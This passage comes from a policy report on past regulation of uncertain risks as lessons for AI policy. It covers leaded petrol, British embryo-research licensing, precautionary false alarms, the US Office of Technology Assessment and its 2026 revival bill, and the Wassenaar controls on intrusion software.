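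The government didn't. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades most American research on lead and health came from Kehoe, who became Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont funded. At the 1925 conference Kehoe had promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed a real danger to the public. But Kehoe's laboratory then produced most of the evidence, so whether anyone showed such a danger depended on what Kehoe chose to study and how. This information capture extended to Britain, where a government committee reviewing the safety of leaded petrol in 1930 had to rely heavily on data from Kehoe and from the American study.

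Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm below a fairly high threshold. His evidence was that everyone he tested had some lead in them, including farmers in a Mexican village far from traffic, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. In 1959 the Public Health Service agreed to let Ethyl raise the amount of lead in petrol. The service's advisers said it was regrettable that it had never carried out the research recommended in 1926.

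The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. That work required extremely clean laboratories, because lead from the surroundings contaminated every sample. In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that the average American carried about a hundred times as much lead as people would have carried naturally. Kehoe had measured what was typical in an already polluted population and mistaken it for what was natural. Patterson was an independent researcher who had come to the subject by accident, and nobody had consulted him about petrol.

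The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, proposed health-based limits on lead in petrol in February 1972, on thin evidence. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an insider's account, reports that few published studies supported the proposal and that the official coordinating it struggled to find scientists who would back it in public. The EPA relied mainly on changes in the blood of people with more than 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre, whereas the level that now prompts concern in the United States is 3.5. It went ahead because it interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. Ethyl sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976.

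Catalytic converters also helped phase out leaded petrol. Car makers began fitting them to most new American cars in the mid-1970s to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so those cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on health. The final American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the damage by combining blood tests from 11,616 young children with population data and an earlier estimate of the IQ points a child loses at each level of lead. They calculated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. They also calculated that the population had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person on average, and that people born between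 1966 and 1970 had lost 5.9 points each. In a later study, reported in Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024), the same team used a similar method to estimate the harm to mental health.

These figures are less exact than they look. The national blood tests began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier levels from sales of leaded petrol. The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and other sources, although petrol was the largest source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. A ban in 1926 would probably have prevented most of the loss, but not all of it.

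The government consulted independent experts within months of the deaths, and they were candid about what they did not know. In terms of the earlier worked example, the government chose to wait but did nothing to raise *q*, the chance of learning what it needed to know. It left the research to the companies, which stood to lose if lead proved harmful. A 1926 law requiring regular blood tests of city children, funded by a small tax on petrol, would have restricted nobody and might have saved decades of delay. Chemists could then measure lead in blood, but not very accurately, so the tests might still have missed the smaller effects.

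### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 Louise Brown was born in England, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, public attitudes to IVF were fairly favourable at first but then became more critical. The technique left spare embryos, and no law covered whether scientists could experiment on them.

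In July 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Most of its 16 members were not scientists. The committee included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one embryologist, Anne McLaren. It also heard from the public. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that the committee's report, like an American one from 1979, drew on meetings and hundreds of letters.

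The members could not agree on when a human life begins, and decided they did not need to. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, they called this a mixture of factual and moral judgments and asked a practical question instead: up to what stage was it justifiable to destroy an embryo? Their report, published in July 1984, recommended allowing research under licence for 14 days after fertilisation and making any later research a crime. Three members wanted no research at all, and four others would have allowed it only on embryos left over from treatment.

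McLaren's technical advice mattered most in setting the 14-day limit, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*. At about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that the embryo can then no longer split into twins, so it is clearly one individual for the first time. *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* instead gives the main reason as the start of nervous system development at about day 17, from which the committee took off a few days to be safe. Whichever reason mattered more, a non-specialist can understand the rule and an inspector can check it by looking at a date.

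Parliament took six years to act on the report. In 1985 the Medical Research Council, which distributes public research money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Its members included doctors, scientists and lay people. It visited clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit. It could refuse or withdraw approval, but it had no legal power to close a clinic or prosecute anyone. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to hint to the government that a voluntary body was meant to be temporary.

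The delay left patients without statutory protection, and a clinic that ignored the authority risked only its reputation and its access to grants. Researchers didn't know whether Parliament would make their work a crime. In February 1985, Members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available for debate.

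In April 1990 the House of Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old. The number of members voting against research had fallen only a little since 1985, but the number voting for it had risen by almost 300. Scientists and patients' groups had spent those years explaining what the research was for. Days before the vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease, which gave members an example of a benefit. If Parliament had legislated in 1985, it would probably have banned the research that made this testing possible.

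This is good evidence for waiting, because members learned what the research could achieve and had five years of evidence that a licensing system could work. They learned little embryology that Warnock's committee had lacked. But the delay could easily have helped opponents of the research instead. A scandal at a clinic in 1988 might have revived Powell's bill, and supporters would then have regretted not settling the matter sooner.

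The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the 14-day limit into law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began licensing in 1991. Every research project on human embryos in Britain needs its own licence from the Authority. This arrangement worked well for at least one technique that did not exist when the Act was passed. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute applied to edit the genes of embryos with CRISPR. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* explains that the Act already covered the proposal, so the regulator could judge it without waiting for Parliament.

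The Act dealt less smoothly with cloning, because it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. The drafters had years of expert advice, but the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996 exposed the gap. In November 2001 a High Court judge held that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency ban on placing one in a woman's womb. Higher courts later decided that the Act had covered them all along. Longer consultation in the 1980s would probably not have caught this, since most biologists then doubted that anyone could clone an adult mammal. Parliament limited the damage because it could amend the law quickly and had a regulator in place.

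The 14-day limit was also easy to obey for its first three decades. Scientists in the 1980s struggled to keep embryos alive for anywhere near two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* dates the first cultures to approach the limit to 2016, when an American team and a British team both ended their experiments by day 14. Until then, the rule had reassured the public while preventing almost no feasible research. Now that it does prevent some, scientists are asking whether to extend it to 28 days. Developers are unlikely to take 32 years to reach a limit on AI.

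### Why the results differed

The American committee had no company members, while McLaren ran a research unit for the Medical Research Council and her field stood to gain from a permissive rule. Conflicts of interest therefore don't explain the different outcomes. Most members of Warnock's committee came from outside medicine and science, so McLaren had to persuade colleagues with no stake in embryology. The American committee consisted entirely of medical and scientific experts. They gave a careful answer to a narrow question about present evidence, and nobody on the committee had the job of asking who should bear the risk if that evidence turned out to be incomplete.

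The source of research money probably mattered more. In the United States, the companies that sold the additive paid for the studies of its safety. In Britain, much of the money for embryo research was public, and the Medical Research Council could make compliance with the voluntary rules a condition of its grants, which gave someone other than the researchers a means of control. Public money did not guarantee good judgment, since the council had refused in 1971 to fund the work that led to Louise Brown's birth.

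The interim restraints also differed. Ethyl suspended sales for about a year and resumed them once the committee had reported, although the hardest question was still open. After that, the only restraint was an informal limit on the amount of lead, which Ethyl later persuaded the Public Health Service to relax. The British authority continued its inspections until a statutory regulator replaced it. The United States had no federal body with the power to restrict leaded petrol on health grounds until the EPA was created, 44 years after the committee's report.

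The United States received much the same advice on embryo research as Britain, and received it earlier, so it offers a partial check on these explanations. In 1979 an ethics board advising the federal health department cautiously supported the research and proposed a limit of 14 days. The government let the board's mandate lapse in 1980 without acting on the report. Federal rules required the board to approve any federally funded IVF research, so public funding was blocked for more than a decade. Private clinics carried on with very little federal oversight. This suggests that the British result depended mainly on giving someone the job of carrying out the advice, and not much on the quality of the advice.

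The comparison has limits because the two problems differed in ways that governments did not control. Lead poisoning from exhaust was invisible, and few people campaigned about it after 1926, while embryo research had passionate opponents who would have noticed any breach of the rules. Leaded petrol was also very profitable and used by almost everyone, whereas embryo research took place in a few laboratories. AI is closer to leaded petrol in its profits and number of users, but it attracts far more public attention than lead did.

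### How typical the lead case is

People who want governments to act early often cite leaded petrol, but a single disaster is weak evidence of how often waiting goes wrong. Governments also make the opposite mistake and restrict things that turn out to be harmless. The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* includes lead among many cases in which governments ignored warnings. Its editors chose the cases in the first volume because the warnings had proved right. They invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

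Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as excessive regulation or a needless scare. They then checked each one against the current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

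Only four cases passed. The US government promoted extra planting of corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, vaccinated people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, and was slow to allow irradiation of food. Hansen and Tickner's full list puts the other 84 into five groups:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
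| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had reached the same conclusion from the same 88 cases. Four of the 88 were false alarms, which is less than 5 percent, but the 88 include 32 cases where nobody knows whether the alarm was false and 11 where no government regulated. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict either way, the four false alarms amount to one in eight.

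Even that may be too low. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, regulators often assume the worst plausible level of danger as a precaution, and Cox complained that the reviewers treated such assumptions as measurements. The reviewers also required strong evidence of safety to call a risk a false alarm, but only a hazard and some exposure to it to call the risk real.

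The definition also leaves out the main complaint of many critics of regulation, which is about expensive rules against small risks. If a government spent a billion dollars to prevent one case of illness, Hansen and Tickner's method would not count that as a false alarm, because the risk was real. They acknowledge that deciding whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective, and that other researchers might sort the 88 cases differently.

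The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because it prevents the review from showing what share of all precautionary laws were mistakes. Most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics of regulation, who picked disputes that had attracted attention. The sample would therefore miss a needless rule that nobody wrote a book about, or a useful product that a company abandoned because of one. The review does show that many of the critics' favourite examples, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, were poor ones. The agency's own collection of ignored warnings is skewed the other way, towards cases where governments should have acted sooner.

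Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, examined 15 pieces of EU legislation and court decisions to see when officials had thought it right to act before the science was settled. They found no consistent answer. Legislators had not clearly defined how serious or how uncertain a danger had to be to justify action. The courts were more consistent because they required plausible evidence of a hazard. The lack of a settled standard may well lead legislatures to act too hastily on some dangers and too slowly on others.

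Of the four false alarms, swine flu is the most useful here because the government consulted experts and they favoured acting. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu specialists, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole population, and Congress approved $135 million with little debate. The epidemic never arrived, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme in December. By then they knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

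Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong on the evidence available, and a pandemic like that of 1918 could have killed millions. But they criticise the consultation. Several of the scientists who met Ford felt he had already decided. At an earlier meeting of government advisers, one member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have kept most of the benefit of waiting. Officials who discussed this during a break thought that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. They may have been right, but the committee never debated the idea.

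## The US Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it

The experts on leaded petrol and swine flu advised the executive branch. Congress had few technical advisers of its own, and some members began to complain about this in the 1960s. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology. The OTA is still the best-known attempt to give a legislature its own technical staff. Congress closed it in 1995, and in October 2026 five members introduced a bill to bring it back.

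### How the office worked

A board of twelve members of Congress governed OTA, three from each party in each chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years, and the board appointed a director for up to six years. Only the board, the director or the chair of a committee could start a study, though a committee's senior minority member could ask the chair to request one.

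Congress gave the office $2 million for its first year and $21.3 million for 1995, its last full one. From 1985 the law capped its permanent staff at 143, so it also hired many contractors from universities and elsewhere. Because the law barred it from running laboratories, it mostly reviewed other people's research. It produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to short background papers.

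The agency's first years went badly. By 1977, the first director and the board's Republican vice chair had both resigned, according to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). A newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing expert panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, deliberately stayed out of party disputes.

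### The polygraph study

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) illustrates how the agency's studies worked. In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democratic chair of the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA to review the evidence on lie detectors. The subject became urgent in March, when President Reagan authorised agencies to require employees to take a polygraph test during leak investigations and the Defense Department proposed testing people with access to highly classified information.

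Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Boston University, led the research alongside OTA's own analysts. An advisory panel of 12 included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and several academics. The academics included David Lykken, a leading critic of lie detectors, and his well-known opponent David Raskin, who defended their use in criminal investigations. The project also drew on information or comments from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, polygraph examiners and a civil liberties group. OTA alone was responsible for the text, so the panel did not have to agree on it.

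OTA published the study in November, nine months after the request. It found that federal agencies gave about 23,000 polygraph tests in 1982, up from about 7,000 in 1973. Only four existing studies dealt directly with employee screening, and all four had serious flaws, so the evidence did not establish that screening worked. OTA found meaningful evidence of validity only for investigations of specific crimes, and even there it warned against generalising. Brooks and Horton had asked only about validity, so the study left out privacy, ethics and whether the tests were useful for other reasons, such as frightening people into confessing.

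In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from screening workers with lie detectors. The bill text in the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) makes much the same distinction that OTA had made. It would have banned screening but let an employer request a test while investigating a particular theft or other loss.

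The connection between OTA's study and the Act is looser than it seems. OTA had studied government employees, but the Act exempted government employers. The American Polygraph Association (1988) wrote in its journal that the Act followed more than 25 years of federal bills and hearings. The study probably gave supporters a better argument, but they had been trying to pass such a law since long before it came out. As for the federal policy that had prompted the request, the Justice Department announced a further expansion of testing in October 1983, a month before the study was published.

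### Options without recommendations

OTA normally described several options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has contrasted this with the National Academies, the scientific bodies that also advise the government. The Academies generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do, but many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of their options and decide for themselves.

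Someone still has to decide which options to include and which effects to count. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center that OTA sometimes gave the misleading impression that such analysis could be objective, when every study involved value judgments. For example, OTA's study of polygraph validity addressed a fair question, but a reader who cared mainly about privacy would have wanted a different study.

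Avoiding recommendations also did little to protect OTA when a technical finding alone undermined a policy. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, on Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect shield was too remote to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it, and OTA refused after they advised against withdrawal.

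The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. It said that specialists from the missile programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy, and that some OTA staff had put discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. In the same paper, Heritage praised OTA's independence and called its quality control as careful as that of other congressional agencies. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA had long since given up any pretence of objectivity. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House as a Democrat, later defended the office, saying that the technology plainly would not work as its supporters claimed.

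Carter turned out to be right about the engineering, since the programme ended in 1993 without producing such a shield. That did not help OTA much, because its critics remembered the paper as an attack on a Republican president by an agency that had worked mostly for Democratic committee chairs.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, after 40 years in the minority in the House, and set out to cut the cost of government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but said that other agencies did the same work. He named the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes and is now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Critics also complained that OTA's studies were slow. Robert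 Walker, a former chair of the House Committee on Science, said in 2001 that the studies too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Participants at a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take 18 months or more.

OTA's defenders came from both parties. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Research Service was too busy with members' requests to do OTA's kind of study. Henry Hyde, a Republican, backed a plan to cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and move the rest into the Research Service. The House adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions there, but the Senate Appropriations Committee thought the merger would damage the Research Service, and the final law closed OTA instead. It shut on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's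 *The OTA Legacy*.

OTA's closure left a gap, which counts against the claim that it duplicated other agencies' work. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published only 16 by April 2020. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, but its requests soon fell back to their old level. The complaint that OTA was slow is harder to dismiss, because it came from OTA's supporters as well as its opponents.

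Explanations of the closure differ. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and conservative hostility to independent expertise. Goldman argues that OTA had earned the trust of both parties by the late 1980s but closed because too few members ever used it. The rule on who could request a study must have contributed to the low use. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, so it had few supporters left once those chairs lost their posts. In 1995 the new House majority did not appoint members to its board.

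### What Congress has now

GAO's technology team is the closest thing OTA has to a successor. It began with a $500,000 trial in 2002, a study of fingerprint scans and similar ways to identify people at borders. In 2019 GAO set up a separate science and technology team with 49 staff. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 staff for the team in 2025 and reported 32 technology assessments since 2019. Like OTA's reports, these assessments offer policy options. The team also writes two-page briefings, which usually take three months.

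In one of those briefings, from March 2024, GAO warned that tools for detecting deepfakes had limited effectiveness in practice and that watermarks had their own problems. Ron De Jesus complained that the drafters of the California and Florida watermark bills had overlooked similar problems. GAO writes its briefings for Congress, but anyone can read them, so a state legislator could have had this warning for free.

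The team also comments on bills before they are final, a task poorly suited to OTA's long studies. In 2023 and 2024, GAO's specialists advised eight committees and five members on 17 draft bills. In one case, they advised committee staff on several AI bills for six months before the committee amended them, and sometimes replied within 24 hours. All of this information comes from GAO, which does not report how often the drafters took its advice.

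The team's position is less secure than its growth suggests. As of 2020, Congress had never passed a law giving GAO the job of technology assessment, and had relied instead on instructions in committee reports. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO's budget had been flat since 2024 and that, even with the increase it was requesting, its total staff would be 10.2 percent smaller than at the end of that year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* proposes giving the team its own budget line and guaranteeing the independence of its research.

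The Congressional Research Service still answers questions quickly and writes background reports, but it does not do long technical studies like OTA's. More reports would not help much if committees had nobody able to use them, and committees have lost staff. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed the arrangements in 2019 at Congress's request, found that the number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and creating a small office to help committees recruit technical advisers.

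Fellowships fill part of this gap by placing scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a programme since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of its fellows. TechCongress, founded in the 2010s, places people with backgrounds in computing. Fellows work in the office writing the bill, so they can catch a bad definition as soon as someone drafts it.

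The main criticism is about who pays the fellows, since Congress generally doesn't. In 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the fellows drew attention towards hypothetical catastrophes and towards rules that might favour the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. Politico later reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

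Fellows can give honest advice whoever pays them, but donors still influence which subjects get a fellow. An office with only one technical adviser also has nobody to check that person's advice. OTA dealt with this by putting people who disagreed on the same panel. The alternative to fellows may be worse, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls TechCongress a good start and raises much greater concern about lobbyists for AI companies, who are offering members ready-made bills. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

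### The British office

The British Parliament has had a smaller office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. It began with private donations, and Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. Members of both Houses and outside scientists sit on its board. The office mainly publishes four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. Like OTA's reports, they make no recommendations. Many of the office's fellows are doctoral students who stay for about three months, often with funding from public research councils.

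The office has outlived OTA by three decades, probably in part because it is cheap and its briefings are short enough for a busy member to read. But its job is more modest, because the British government drafts most of the bills that Parliament passes, and advice to members usually helps them question a bill that already exists. In the United States, members and committee staff write many of the bills themselves, so the same advice could reach them before they start drafting.

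### The 2026 revival bill

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a board. It came closest in 2019, when the House voted for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget after inflation, but the final spending law left the money out. A bill from the same Congress would have let any member request a study, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. That would have removed one cause of OTA's weak support, but the bill also failed. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) lists 11 sponsors, all Democrats, for a later House version.

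Calls to revive the office grew in the autumn of 2026 as Congress debated AI. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, and Moran both argued for it in magazines. On 29 October Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a new House bill with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. In their joint press release, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), Sean Casten of Illinois said he felt confident judging energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

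Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that a bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology, which would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors introduced it with only about two months left in the session.

The two-week limit responds to the old complaint about slowness, which is more serious for AI than it was for polygraphs. The polygraph had changed little in decades, so OTA's findings were still useful five years later. At METR's estimated rate, the length of software task that AI can complete would double five times, or grow 32-fold, during an 18-month study, so a report on what the best models could do would be badly out of date when it was published. A long study would hold up better on slower-moving questions, such as how other industries report accidents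 or what inspectors need in order to check a company's safety claims.

An office that mostly gave quick answers would do what GAO and the Congressional Research Service already do, leaving it open to the charge of duplication that helped to close OTA. The bill directs the new office to coordinate with both agencies, but that alone does not give it a distinct job. Congress lacks a regular way to have opposing experts examine a disputed question together, as the polygraph panel did, and two weeks is too short for such an examination. The new office could do both kinds of work, but probably not for $6 million a year, the most recent figure supporters have requested.

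The bill's staffing plan also risks creating conflicts of interest. The office could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. An engineer on leave from an AI company could advise Congress on rules for that company while expecting to return to it.

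## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

In December 2013 a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of spyware, but their definition also covered much of the software that protects computers from attack. Engineers explained the mistake in detail once the United States published a draft rule, and the governments corrected most of it in 2016 and 2017. Although the measure was an export control rather than a broad statute, its drafters had a problem that anyone drafting an AI bill will recognise. They had to define the software they wanted to restrict without covering similar software that they didn't.

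### The 2013 definition

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the controls to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes how Ethiopia's government used a product from Gamma International, a British and German company, against a US citizen in Maryland. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, discovered this before the US government did. Existing export rules did not cover some of these products, so Britain and France, which had both been criticised for their exports, each proposed a new control.

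They took their proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that keeps a common list of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and each member applies the list through its own law, usually by making companies get a licence before they export a listed item. The members revise the list every December, and all of them must agree to any change.

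One of the new controls covered systems that monitor traffic across a whole national network. The other, which Export Law Blog traces to a British proposal, covered "intrusion software" and caused most of the trouble. To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. It also had to either extract or change data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

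The governments controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means technical information. They deliberately left intrusion software itself off the list because, according to Wolf (2016) in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, anyone with an infected computer might otherwise become an exporter by forwarding an email. They exempted anything in the public domain, basic research, and a few named tools such as debuggers, which programmers use to find errors.

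Wolf, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, named Gamma, Hacking Team of Italy and Vupen of France as the companies whose products the governments had in mind.

### Whom the negotiators consulted

Two House subcommittees asked about this in January 2016, and the hearing transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), gives the fullest account. Wolf testified that Commerce shows such proposals to technical advisory committees of industry volunteers. The relevant committees had seen the original idea and did not object, because they thought it would affect very few products.

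Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec said that, to the company's knowledge, no cybersecurity company sat on those committees at the time, and the wording the committees saw was not the wording that Wassenaar adopted. Wolf said that Commerce did have a committee on cybersecurity then, but he did not say who belonged to it. Both accounts could be true if its members came from other parts of the computer industry.

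Some technical people did take part. The Department of Homeland Security gave technical advice, according to its cybersecurity chief, Phyllis Schneck. Privacy International, a campaign group that had wanted controls on spyware, reports in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that it talked to technical experts who had helped draft the text. But the testimony doesn't identify anyone working in network defense or vulnerability research who read the final wording before the governments agreed to it.

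Readers had doubts as soon as the wording was public. Just Security, a law and policy site, asked whether the controls would restrict the exchange of knowledge about software flaws. Privacy International worried that the control on technology could catch legitimate security products, and complained that governments had not engaged with outsiders earlier. Negotiators then assured both organizations that they were targeting commercial surveillance systems. The assurance was no doubt sincere, but licensing officers and company lawyers have to apply the words on the list.

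### Why the text covered defensive work

People who defend computers have to do much of what attackers do. They look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and write exploits, which are pieces of code that use those flaws, to find out how serious the flaws are. In July 2015, Sergey Bratus, an academic security researcher at Dartmouth College with close ties to industry, sent the Commerce Department a long comment that worked through the consequences of this overlap.

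In penetration testing, a company pays specialists to break into its own network. The specialists' tools have to evade monitoring and defeat protections, because a real attacker's tools would. Testers, unlike attackers, have the owner's permission, but the definition made no exception for authorized use.

The word "communicate" caused trouble for antivirus companies. Their engineers run captured malware in a "sandbox", a sealed-off environment where they can watch it safely. Bratus (2015) pointed out that a sandbox is software specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so the text controlled it. Training courses had a similar problem because they give students deliberately flawed programs to break into, and a correct answer is itself intrusion software.

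Even software repairs could fall under the definition. Power stations and banks run some programs for twenty years or more, long after the original maker has stopped supporting them. If another company writes an update, it meets both parts of the definition, because it has to get around the program's own protection against tampering and then change how the program runs.

Under the control on technology, a researcher who found a software flaw could send the maker an exploit without a licence, but might need a licence to explain how the exploit worked. Bratus wrote that without the explanation, makers often block the sample exploit and leave the underlying flaw in place. Published information was exempt, so the control favoured publishing a flaw before anyone had fixed it, which is the most dangerous way to report it because attackers learn about it too.

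Iain Mulholland, a senior security engineer at the software company VMware, described a real case to the House subcommittees. A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, had found a serious flaw in a VMware product. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. By Mulholland's count, the work would have required licences to export from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of those countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada. VMware would have needed more licences inside its American offices, because telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology counts as an export.

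### The American draft and the comments on it

The US government usually puts Wassenaar changes into force without asking the public, because the law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from notice and comment. This time, according to Wolf, Commerce staff began to worry while drafting the rule that the control reached much further than they and their advisers had understood. On 20 May 2015 the department published the rule in the Federal Register as a proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, and invited comments. It asked, among other things, whether the rule would harm legitimate research on vulnerabilities.

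The American draft added new problems. It required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions, even for a company sending a tool to its own foreign office. It also set a policy of denying licences by default for products with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides inside a system and alters how it works, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Bratus objected that neither term has a fixed meaning. Antivirus programs use rootkit techniques to watch for intruders, and any discovery worth publishing is new to some defenders, which makes it a zero-day for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that Britain's version of the control did not restrict reports of flaws, while the American one might (EFF 2015).

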